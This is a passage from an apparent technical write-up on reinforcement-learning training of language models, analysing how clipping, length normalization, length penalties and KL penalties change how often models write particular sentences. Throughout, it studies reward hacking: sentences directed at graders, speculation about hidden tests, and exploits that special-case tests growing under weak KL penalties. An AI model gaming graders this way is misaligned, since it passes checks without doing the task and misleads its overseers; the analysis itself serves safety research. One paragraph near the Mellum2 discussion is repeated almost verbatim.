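Clipping only roughly limits how fast a token's probability can grow. It ignores a token's own updates only after the probability ratio has passed the cap, so one large update can overshoot the cap, and updates from other tokens can push the ratio further. A sentence's probability can also grow faster than that of any one of its tokens. If its opening depends on two uncertain tokens, such as "The" and then "hidden", each token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2 per batch and the sentence's by a factor of 1.44. At that rate, the sentence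 could go from 1% to 10% in seven batches.

Clipping also upsets the cancellation between passes and failures. Suppose the sentence in the running example has just passed the cap, rising from 10% to a little over 12%. The 70 passing rollouts with the sentence no longer count, but the 30 failing ones still do, because clipping excludes failures only when the ratio falls below 0.8. In the earlier table of 1,000 rollouts, removing the 70 passes changes the total push from +18 to about −12. The remaining updates on that batch therefore keep the sentence's probability near the cap, even though the sentence helps. The same happens to a useless sentence whose probability rose by chance. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) describes the general bias, in which clipping removes positive shifts and leaves a negative average where it would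 otherwise be zero.

Below the cap, the ratio weights each token's update. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) objects that, in successful rollouts, this gives more weight to tokens that have already gained probability and less to tokens that have lost it. This is an odd way to assign credit, but the weight is there to correct for rollouts that came from an older model.

Clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In the *DAPO* experiments, the tokens that hit the upper cap tended to be unlikely ones, with an average probability below 0.2. Clipping can still have a large effect on an update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that the usual clipped gradient differed in direction by about 47 degrees from one that used all the samples in a single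 step.

### Raising, softening or averaging the cap

DAPO raises the upper cap from 20% to 28% to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model's responses to a prompt become nearly identical early in training. It leaves the lower cap at 20% because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero. The table shows the fewest batches in which a token could reach a probability of 10% under each upper cap.

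| Starting probability | 20% cap | 28% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 | 19 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 5% | 4 | 3 |

When the developers added their techniques one at a time, the higher cap raised the score on a competition benchmark from 36 to 38, and all the techniques together raised it from 30 to 50. Meng and colleagues compared the two caps on a smaller model and found that the higher one changed more positions and more often promoted tokens that were initially very unlikely. A higher cap therefore lets the probability of any rare opening increase more, including one directed at the grader.

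MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found that this wasn't enough for its reasoning model. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model and often marked a fork in the reasoning. Their probability ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch, so clipping excluded them from the other 15 updates. In controlled experiments, the company identified clipping as the main reason long reasoning failed to develop.

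Its replacement, CISPO, keeps every token in the update and caps only the weight:

$$\min(r_t,\, 1+\varepsilon)\; A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

CISPO caps each token's importance-sampling weight and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so a token whose weight exceeds the cap still affects the update. In MiniMax's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half as many training steps.

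For the sentence about empty input, the main difference is that CISPO treats passes and failures alike. Past the cap, the 70 passes still outweigh the 30 failures, so the sentence keeps gaining probability. Capping the weight introduces a smaller bias, because the weight no longer fully corrects for the rollouts having come from an older policy.

Without a hard stop, training can also become less stable. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compared CISPO and DAPO on arithmetic puzzles with a three-billion-parameter model. When the number of updates per batch rose from 2 to 16, CISPO's score fell from 74 to 55, while DAPO's stayed at about 74. On mathematics benchmarks with a larger model, both lost two to three points. CISPO's advantage evidently depends on the model and the task, but researchers still use CISPO as a baseline, for example in *Regularized Score Centering*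 (2026).

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which applies clipping to whole responses. It averages the ratios of all $T$ tokens geometrically:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If $s$ passes its limit in the direction of the advantage, the entire response contributes nothing to the update. Otherwise, every token in it gets the same weight $s$.

A single branch point hardly affects this average. Suppose the first word of the sentence doubles in probability in a 1,000-token response and nothing else changes. Token-level clipping would have clipped that word at a ratio of 1.2, but $s$ is only 1.0007. GSPO's clipping limits are of a different order of magnitude from GRPO's, so even 1.0007 may count as a noticeable change, but an average change of 0.1% in the other tokens would matter more. GSPO therefore doesn't separately limit how fast a rare sentence's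 probability can change. How long the sentence keeps contributing depends on how much the rest of the response has changed.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes this design because a response that exceeds the limit loses all its tokens, including those that barely changed, and because large local changes can disappear in the average. The limit seems to matter more than the weighting. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model using a version of GSPO with and without the weight $s$, keeping the clipping in both runs. The two learning curves mostly overlapped.

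### The dispute over random rewards

Random rewards can isolate the effect of clipping. If a coin flip decides whether each rollout counts as a success, every sentence has a pass-rate gap of zero, so any consistent change must come from something other than credit.

Chen and colleagues summarize two earlier papers that disagree about the effect of training on random rewards. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported striking improvements on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 for Qwen-Math models, but not for several other model families. They attributed the improvements to the upper cap, which lets an update raise a 50% token by up to 10 percentage points but a 1% token by only 0.2. They argued that random rewards would therefore amplify whatever the model already tended to write, which would raise accuracy if those tendencies were good. Oertell and colleagues (2025) disputed the improvements. In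 their experiments, random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm, and they attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards, several times each with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains. In the runs with clipping, accuracy sometimes declined, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. A distilled Llama model trained without clipping also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150.

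They also calculate that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because under random rewards the unclipped part is mostly noise that cancels over many rollouts, while even a small bias accumulates if its direction stays the same.

Such a bias did show up in the model's entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping makes a model more deterministic but provides no useful learning signal. This partly agrees with Shao and colleagues, since a more deterministic model produces its most probable continuations more often. Whether this improves accuracy depends on whether those continuations are correct. On harder training problems, the same Qwen model's accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

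The cause of the gains is still unclear. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because randomly mislabeling their responses does less harm. Their formula can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but not why it rises. In a group of 16 responses with 12 correct, true rewards would give the correct responses a combined advantage of 3 before division by the standard deviation. The expected loss from random labels is also 3, so the correct responses get no credit on average.

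When a habit such as commenting on the tests has no effect on reward, the effect of clipping depends on how common the habit already is. If the model makes these comments 10% of the time, clipping cuts off some of the increases in probability that they get by chance, so they should slowly become rarer. At 90%, clipping limits the rarer alternatives instead, so reinforcement learning may make the comments nearly universal even though they never help. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the total number of comments could hide both.

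Random rewards would also be a good control for studying these habits. Researchers could start several runs from the same checkpoint, assign rewards by coin flip, and measure how often the model begins a grader-directed sentence at a fixed set of prefixes. Changes in different directions across runs would suggest random drift. A consistent rise that disappeared when clipping was turned off would suggest that clipping caused it. If the habit grew much faster with real rewards than in any of these runs, drift and clipping would be unlikely to explain the difference.

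## Length normalization and length penalties

Rollouts vary in length, and most training software divides the summed token losses by some number of tokens. If that number is the rollout's own length, a useless sentence can become more common just because the failures that follow it are long. Many developers also penalize length directly, so a helpful sentence has to raise the pass rate enough to offset the penalty for its added length.

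### Three ways to combine token losses

Write $S_i$ for the sum of the token losses in rollout $i$, each of which already includes the advantage, and $T_i$ for the length of that rollout. Lambert compares three ways to combine these losses for a group of $G$ rollouts. The original GRPO averages within each rollout, then across rollouts:

$$L = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{T_G}\right)$$

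*DAPO* averages over all the tokens in the group:

$$L = \frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{T_1 + \dots + T_G}$$

Dr. GRPO, the method that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed, divides by a constant, usually the maximum number of tokens a rollout may have:

$$L = \frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G \, L_{\max}}$$

The table applies all three to a group of two rollouts, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 3,000, under a limit of 4,000.

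| Method | Weight of a token in the short rollout | Weight of a token in the long rollout | Long rollout's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-rollout average | 1/2,000 | 1/6,000 | 50% |
| Average over all tokens | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 75% |
| Constant | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | 75% |

Within this group, the last two methods differ only in overall scale. Across groups, they differ slightly more, because averaging over a group's tokens gives each token less weight when the group's rollouts are long.

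According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), people often make this choice unknowingly, through one line of code. This happens with PPO as well as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula is a plain sum. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

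Lambert warns that results can change when the software splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. If each micro-batch holds one rollout and the software averages over its tokens, a loss labeled an "average over all tokens" is actually a per-rollout average.

### What a long rollout dilutes

All three methods scale every token in a rollout by the same number, so the rollout's length doesn't change how much credit one sentence gets relative to the others. For example, a remark about hidden tests has the same relative weight in a rollout of 1,000 tokens as in one of 30,000. If all rollouts had the same length, dividing by that length would have the same effect as choosing a smaller step size.

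The distortion comes from comparing rollouts of different lengths. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) states that under the per-rollout average, a token in rollout $i$ gets a gradient $T_j/T_i$ times as large as a token in rollout $j$ with the same advantage. In the table, a token in the short rollout has three times the weight of one in the long rollout.

That matters because a useless sentence gets no average push only if its passes and failures balance those of the alternatives. The per-rollout average replaces each rollout's advantage $A$ with $A/T$, and $T$ depends on what the model writes after the sentence. For a sentence with frequency $p$ at its branch point, the average push becomes

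$$p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A}{T} \,\middle|\, \text{with}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A}{T} \,\middle|\, \text{without}\right]\right)$$

The baseline no longer cancels, because the update now contains $b/T$, which varies with length. The update can therefore change a sentence's probability even when the pass-rate gap is zero.

Suppose the model passes a task 50% of the time with or without a certain sentence, so that GRPO gives each pass an advantage of $+1$ and each failure $-1$. After the sentence, passing rollouts have 1,000 tokens in total and failing ones have 3,000. Each token of the sentence then has an expected weight of

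$$\frac{0.5}{1000} - \frac{0.5}{3000} = \frac{1}{3000}$$

Suppose also that without the sentence, passes and failures are equally long. The expected weight without it is then zero, so training makes the sentence more common. Training favors it as strongly as it would favor a sentence that raises the pass rate from 50% to 67% when every rollout has 1,000 tokens. That 17-point increase is nearly as large as the 20-point gap in the running example, even though this sentence has no effect on the pass rate.

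This happens only if the sentence changes the relation between length and success, so long failures alone aren't enough. If failures were also three times as long as passes among responses without the sentence, both expected weights would be $1/3000$ and the push would be zero.

### Speculating about the grader when stuck

A model that can't solve a task may speculate about what the tests cover, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The next table compares this speculation with answering at once, on a prompt with an overall pass rate of 50%. It also shows the opposite case, where the model has a nearly finished solution and considers whether the tests might cover something it missed. For simplicity, all rollouts that follow a given choice have the same length.

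| Situation | What the model does next | Pass rate | Length | Expected weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Answers | 10% | 1,000 | −0.0008 |
| Stuck | Speculates about the tests | 10% | 4,000 | −0.0002 |
| Nearly done | Answers | 90% | 1,000 | +0.0008 |
| Nearly done | Considers the tests | 95% | 2,000 | +0.00045 |

When the model is stuck, speculating about the grader doesn't help, but the per-rollout average favors long speculation because a longer failed rollout spreads its penalty over more tokens. The difference of 0.0006 is as large as the one a 30-point gap in pass rate would produce at 1,000 tokens. When the model is nearly done, considering the tests can be part of a useful check, but the same bias makes it less common over training.

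Dividing by a constant removes the bias entirely. Averaging over all tokens removes most of it, since one rollout's length has only a small effect on the total token count. In a group of 16 where the other 15 rollouts average 2,000 tokens, the useless sentence from the previous example would get a push of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 17 under the per-rollout average.

### Measured effects on length

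Failing rollouts tend to be longer than successful ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this on six mathematics benchmarks, even among responses that ended well before the token limit.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. After the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced substantially shorter incorrect responses on the test benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalization.

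*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, with models trained using both the per-rollout average and the average over all tokens. With the per-rollout average, training was unstable for a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, whose incorrect responses became much longer than its correct ones, but stable for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model. The base model's responses to the same prompt varied more than twice as much in relative length as the other model's, which makes the $1/T$ weights more uneven.

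The direction of the bias also depends on how often the model succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Xiao, Gan et al., 2025) found that training only on hard geometry questions made responses much longer and improved accuracy only slightly, while training on easy ones made responses shorter and improved accuracy. This fits the theory, though hard questions may also just need longer answers. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, where the model outputs a list of objects in an image, short rollouts were more likely to have positive advantages early in training. The per-rollout average was therefore expected to teach the model to list fewer objects, so *Falcon Perception-HD* divides by a constant instead of by each rollout's length.

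The effect isn't always large. *R²PO* (2026) reports that on a test of only 100 grade-school problems, incorrect answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is modest in GRPO because passing and failing responses roughly balance, but more serious in GSPO, which clips whole responses. The paper argues that this clipping leaves mostly passing responses in the update, and that the model's responses keep getting shorter because short passing responses get the most weight per token.

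### The objection to averaging over all tokens

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that averaging over all tokens has its own bias. If half the rollouts in a group pass with 1,000 tokens each and the other half fail with 3,000 each, the failures get three-quarters of the total weight. They call this *sign-length coupling*. In their runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, the training loss stayed well above zero when they averaged over all tokens and close to zero when they used the per-rollout average.

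Despite this imbalance, each token still gets the correct credit on average. Plain REINFORCE also counts every token of a long failure in full, and its average update is correct. Before the first update on a batch, the loss is just the average advantage over all tokens with its sign reversed, which is $+0.5$ in this example. A positive loss therefore doesn't show that the gradient is biased.

The imbalance can add noise to the gradient. Late in a long failed response, almost any next token leads to failure, so the updates to the alternative tokens cancel over many rollouts. In a single batch, though, the updates lower the probability of whichever tokens the model happened to sample, across thousands of consecutive positions.

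To fix this, Huang and colleagues average the tokens of passing and failing rollouts separately, then weight the two averages by the number of rollouts in each. In a large group, a token's weight then depends almost entirely on whether its rollout passed, so a useless sentence still gets almost no push on average. But when only one rollout in a group passes, the average for passes covers only that rollout's tokens, so the $1/T$ weight returns for the rollout that GRPO already pushes hardest.

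They trained two models on two datasets for 500 steps each and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. The table gives the results at the last step.

| Model and training data | Per-rollout average | Average over all tokens | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
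| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The best accuracies during training were closer together, so the methods differ mainly in how stable training is late in the run. Averaging over all tokens comes closer to correct credit than the per-rollout average, but it finished with lower accuracy in three of the four settings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of rollout lengths. Averaging over all tokens does better when lengths vary a lot, while the per-rollout average does better when failed rollouts are much longer than successful ones but lengths otherwise vary little.

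### Length penalties as a price per token

A length penalty subtracts something from the reward for each token. In the simplest case the reward is $R - \lambda T$, where $\lambda$ is the price of a token. The averaging result from REINFORCE applies to any reward, so training with a plain sum now makes a sentence more common only if

$$V_{\text{with}} - V_{\text{without}} > \lambda\,\big(T_{\text{with}} - T_{\text{without}}\big)$$

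where $T_{\text{with}}$ and $T_{\text{without}}$ are the average lengths of rollouts with and without the sentence. The sentence has to pay for its own tokens and for any further text it leads to. If it shortens the rest of the reasoning, it can be worth writing even with no effect on the pass rate. Without a price, a useless sentence costs nothing and may simply persist.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a high penalty of 0.005 per token on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At that penalty, the running example's sentence, with its 20-point gap, increases expected reward only if it adds fewer than 40 tokens in total. After 50 training steps, the model's average response to grade-school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still increased, because using 49 fewer tokens reduced the penalty by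 0.245, more than the 0.183 lost in accuracy.

The per-token penalties used for long reasoning are much lower. One method that Nohara and colleagues tested, ALP, multiplies a base penalty by the model's pass rate on the prompt, so easy prompts have a higher penalty. With a base penalty of 0.0001, one of their settings, and a pass rate of 50%, the penalty is 0.00005 per token. To offset its penalty, a remark about the tests of about 12 tokens needs to raise the pass rate by only 0.06 percentage points, while 4,000 tokens of speculation would need to raise it by 20. Even a low per-token penalty therefore strongly discourages long speculation, though it hardly affects a short remark.

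Many penalties apply only to correct rollouts. In RLOO-LP, another method in their comparison, a correct rollout earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{T - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

and an incorrect one earns 0. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct rollouts' lengths on the same prompt. A stuck model with a 10% chance of passing pays only about a tenth of the price, since 90% of its rollouts fail and pay nothing. Long speculation about the grader could therefore survive such a penalty in the rollouts where it is most likely to occur.

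Nohara and colleagues may have run into the same problem when they tried to reproduce a different method, GFPO. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and trained only on the 8 shortest, but responses grew longer than without the filter. They suggest this happened because the filter removed the long failures, so the model never got a negative signal from them.

When a prompt is easy enough that every rollout in a group passes, the rewards differ only by the length penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even tiny differences in length penalty produce advantages of normal size. A grader-directed sentence can't raise the pass rate on such a prompt, so if it makes the rollout longer, training discourages it as strongly as if the reward differences were large.

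### Token limits

A rollout that reaches the token limit usually loses the whole reward, because it is cut off before it gives an answer to grade. The limit doesn't penalize an extra sentence early in a short rollout, but near the limit the same sentence lowers the expected reward by as much as it reduces the chance of finishing with a correct answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes how DAPO makes this loss less abrupt, with a penalty that grows gradually once a rollout passes a set length.

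Some developers penalize a rollout more for exceeding the length limit than for giving a wrong answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) assigns an accuracy reward of −1 to rollouts that exceed the limit, treating this as a more severe failure than an incorrect answer. This favors any sentence that ends a rollout with no prospect of solving the problem, whether it leads to an honest guess or to code that special-cases the tests.

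*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) shows that training can produce such sentences. It penalized wrong answers and let models say "I don't know" instead. Models trained with this penalty on logic puzzles wrote remarks such as "This is taking too long" and "I need to give up", which never appeared without it. These remarks can help a model avoid the penalty by leading it to abstain when it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

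### What length penalties remove

Much of the text that length penalties remove is checking and reconsideration. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models on mathematics with a penalty that adapts to the problem. It reports that the models did less redundant self-verification and wrote less after reaching the answer, with little loss of accuracy. Responses also became shorter in science, coding and other areas outside the training data.

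The post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes how Luc Feron and a colleague investigated why backtracking becomes rarer. They trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with an RLOO-LP penalty and counted how often it wrote "wait" per token. Among correct rollouts for the same prompt, the longest usually had a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short correct rollouts reduced the rate.

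The penalty also changed the model's choice of method. When asked to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text with one error, the original model went through it word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had chosen at the start of its reasoning to check whole paragraphs at once. With about 100 trials per model, this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the theory that a choice at a branch point is penalized for the length of all the text that follows it.

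Whether the loss matters depends on the task. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that rewards for shorter or longer reasoning greatly changed the length of Qwen3 models' responses but had little effect on accuracy for the easiest and hardest questions. Longer responses can also be less accurate. On one set of competition problems, Nohara and colleagues' best four-billion-parameter model with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Both models were trained with averaging over all tokens, so responses can become too long even without the $1/T$ bias. On a harder set, accuracy rose with length across the range they tested.

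A length penalty applied for too long can remove reasoning the model needs. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that predicts shopping queries, reports that a fixed penalty eventually eliminated the reasoning phase faster than the model could learn to do without it. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) avoids this by penalizing only correct rollouts, only once accuracy is steadily improving, and only for length well beyond the shortest correct answer. This method cut average length by 33% in mathematics without losing accuracy, and by 40% on logic problems with a 14-point gain in performance.

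Developers can also penalize particular words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the reward for correct rollouts that contain words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" when training the version of the model that answers without extended thinking. Near the end of training, the model's mathematics rollouts averaged 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The drop per 1,000 characters was smaller, from 0.75 to 0.21, because the responses were also shorter. The same kind of penalty on phrases about tests or graders would probably make those phrases rare too, but the model could learn to express the same thoughts in other words.

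Near the end of training, the model's mathematics rollouts averaged 0.6 such words each, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The drop per 1,000 characters was smaller, from 0.75 to 0.21, because the responses had also become shorter. A similar penalty on phrases about tests or graders would probably make them rare too, but the model could learn to express the same thoughts in other words.

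A general length penalty doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to state what influenced its answer. Feron and a colleague gave their models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often that reasoning stated that the answer depended on the hint. Shorter responses were already more likely to state this, but they estimate that this leaves about 59% of the increase unexplained at the strongest penalty. An earlier paper found the opposite, but it searched for keywords, which also counts responses that mention the hint and then dismiss it. The training problems contained no hints, so the penalty never applied directly to these statements, and the researchers don't know why they became more common.

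## The KL penalty toward a reference model

A KL penalty discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from that of a fixed *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. At the best trade-off between reward and this penalty, a helpful sentence is often only a little more common than it was in the reference model. Many recent recipes use a penalty too small to limit this change much, or no penalty at all.

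### The objective and its optimum

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses is from the reference model's:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. Training then maximizes

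$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the price of one nat in units of reward. To find the optimum, move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

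$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the trained model, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Each rollout's probability under this optimal policy is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, then renormalized.

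With a pass/fail reward, the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every passing rollout and 1 for every failing rollout. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for a pass is about 22,000.

### The ceiling on a sentence's growth

The same rule applies to the rollouts that continue from a single prefix, because fixing the prefix only changes the constant. Suppose the reference model writes a sentence with frequency $p$ at its branch point, passes at a rate of $V_{\text{with}}$ after writing it, and passes at an overall rate of $V$ from that point. Adding up the probabilities of all the rollouts that contain the sentence gives its frequency at the optimum:

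$$p^* = p\; \frac{1 - V_{\text{with}} + V_{\text{with}}\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - V + V\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

In the running example, if the earlier pass rates are the reference model's, then $p = 0.1$, $V_{\text{with}} = 0.7$ and $V = 0.52$.

| $\beta$ | Factor on passing rollouts | Frequency of the sentence | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 10% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 11.6% | 74.6% |
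| 0.3 | 28 | 13.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 13.5% | 99.996% |

Lowering $\beta$ further raises the pass rate toward 100% but leaves the sentence at 13.5%. For a pass/fail reward, the sentence's frequency can grow by at most a factor of $V_{\text{with}}/V$, here $0.70/0.52 = 1.35$. Of 1,000 rollouts from the reference model, 520 pass, and 70 of those contain the sentence. The optimal policy raises the probability of all 520 by the same factor, so the sentence still appears in $70/520 = 13.5\%$ of them, however rare failures become. The model reaches a pass rate of nearly 100% mostly through other choices, such as always writing the check for empty input.

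The ceiling on a sentence's frequency is low only when the reference model can also pass without that sentence. Suppose a task has no honest solution, and a sentence that the reference model writes 0.1% of the time leads to an exploit that passes half the time. The ceiling is then 100%, because every passing rollout contains the sentence. The sentence's frequency rises to only 0.19% at $\beta = 1$, but to 92% at $\beta = 0.1$.

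Without the penalty, any model that always passes is optimal, whether it writes the sentence in every rollout or in none. Training keeps making the sentence more frequent as long as rollouts with it pass more often than rollouts without it, so its frequency could end up anywhere up to 100%.

### Overshooting the ceiling

The ceiling applies at the optimum, but the sentence's frequency can exceed it during training. Suppose training has changed only the choice at the branch point, so the pass rates are still 70% and 50%. The best odds of writing the sentence are then the reference odds times $e^{0.2/\beta}$. The corresponding frequency is 45% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 94% at $\beta = 0.04$, both far above 13.5%. The best frequency falls back toward 13.5% only as the model learns to pass without the sentence.

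Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can move far from the optimum even without sampling noise. They construct a task with one prompt, where the base model gives a best response at least one time in six. Under REINFORCE with exact gradients, the probability of a best response falls almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this. The penalty must be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the probability of a best response has already fallen. The construction applies only to graders that give partial credit, because with a pass/fail reward on one prompt, the average reward is the probability of a best response.

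### Chance drift and the price of a rare sentence

The penalty also acts on sentences that don't help. When the pass-rate gap is zero, the optimal frequency is the reference frequency, so a sentence that grew only by chance gets pulled back. The pull has the same effect as a negative pass-rate gap of

$$\beta \log \frac{\text{current odds}}{\text{reference odds}}$$

If a useless remark's frequency has drifted from 10% to 20%, the logarithm is 0.81. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pull is as strong as if the remark lowered the pass rate by 8 percentage points. If half the rollouts pass, the accumulated pull exceeds one standard deviation of the accumulated noise in REINFORCE's updates after about 240 rollouts from the same prefix. At $\beta = 0.001$, this would take about 2.4 million rollouts, so the remark's frequency would depend largely on chance.

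For a sentence that does help, the question is whether the extra reward covers the cost in nats. Raising a sentence from 0.1% to 10% at one branch point, with everything else unchanged, costs

$$0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.001} + 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.999} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The change adds the sentence to another 9.9% of rollouts, so the gain in expected reward outweighs the KL penalty if the pass-rate gap exceeds $0.37\beta / 0.099$, or about $3.7\beta$.

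| $\beta$ | Pull on a useless sentence that drifted from 10% to 20% | Gap that pays for a rise from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 points | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 8.1 points | 37 points |
| 0.04 | 3.2 points | 15 points |
| 0.001 | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |

At a $\beta$ of 0.001, almost any real benefit is enough to justify making a rare sentence a hundred times more common.

### Four ways to code the penalty

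Nobody can add up the divergence over all possible responses, so training software estimates it from the sampled tokens. With $r_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, the two most common estimators are

$$\text{K1}_t = -\log r_t \qquad\qquad \text{K3}_t = r_t - 1 - \log r_t$$

Both estimators are correct on average when the current model generated the rollout, and K3 is usually less noisy. But the optimizer needs the gradient of the divergence, and a correct estimate of the value can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the estimate for a given rollout and how likely the model is to generate that rollout. If the estimate is a term in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the estimate. If the software instead subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a constant, the update captures only the change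 in the rollout's probability.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the average gradient for each combination, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
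| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Adding the K1 estimator directly to the loss does not penalize drift from the reference model on average. Its gradient at each token is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline drops out of REINFORCE. A larger $\beta$ therefore only adds noise.

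K3 in the loss, the form GRPO popularized, does restrain the model. However, Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that its average gradient at each token is that of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped. They call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the term $r_t - 1$, which is included only to reduce noise.

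The swap matters most for sentences whose frequency has changed a lot. At a branch point with one logit, K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, pulls with strength $\beta(\pi - p)$, where $\pi$ is the sentence's current frequency and $p$ is its reference frequency. The correct gradient's strength is $\beta\,\pi(1-\pi)$ times the log of the odds ratio. When a sentence has risen from 0.1% to 10%, K3 in the loss therefore pushes it back down less than a quarter as strongly as the correct penalty would. When a sentence has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, it pulls it back up about 21 times as strongly.

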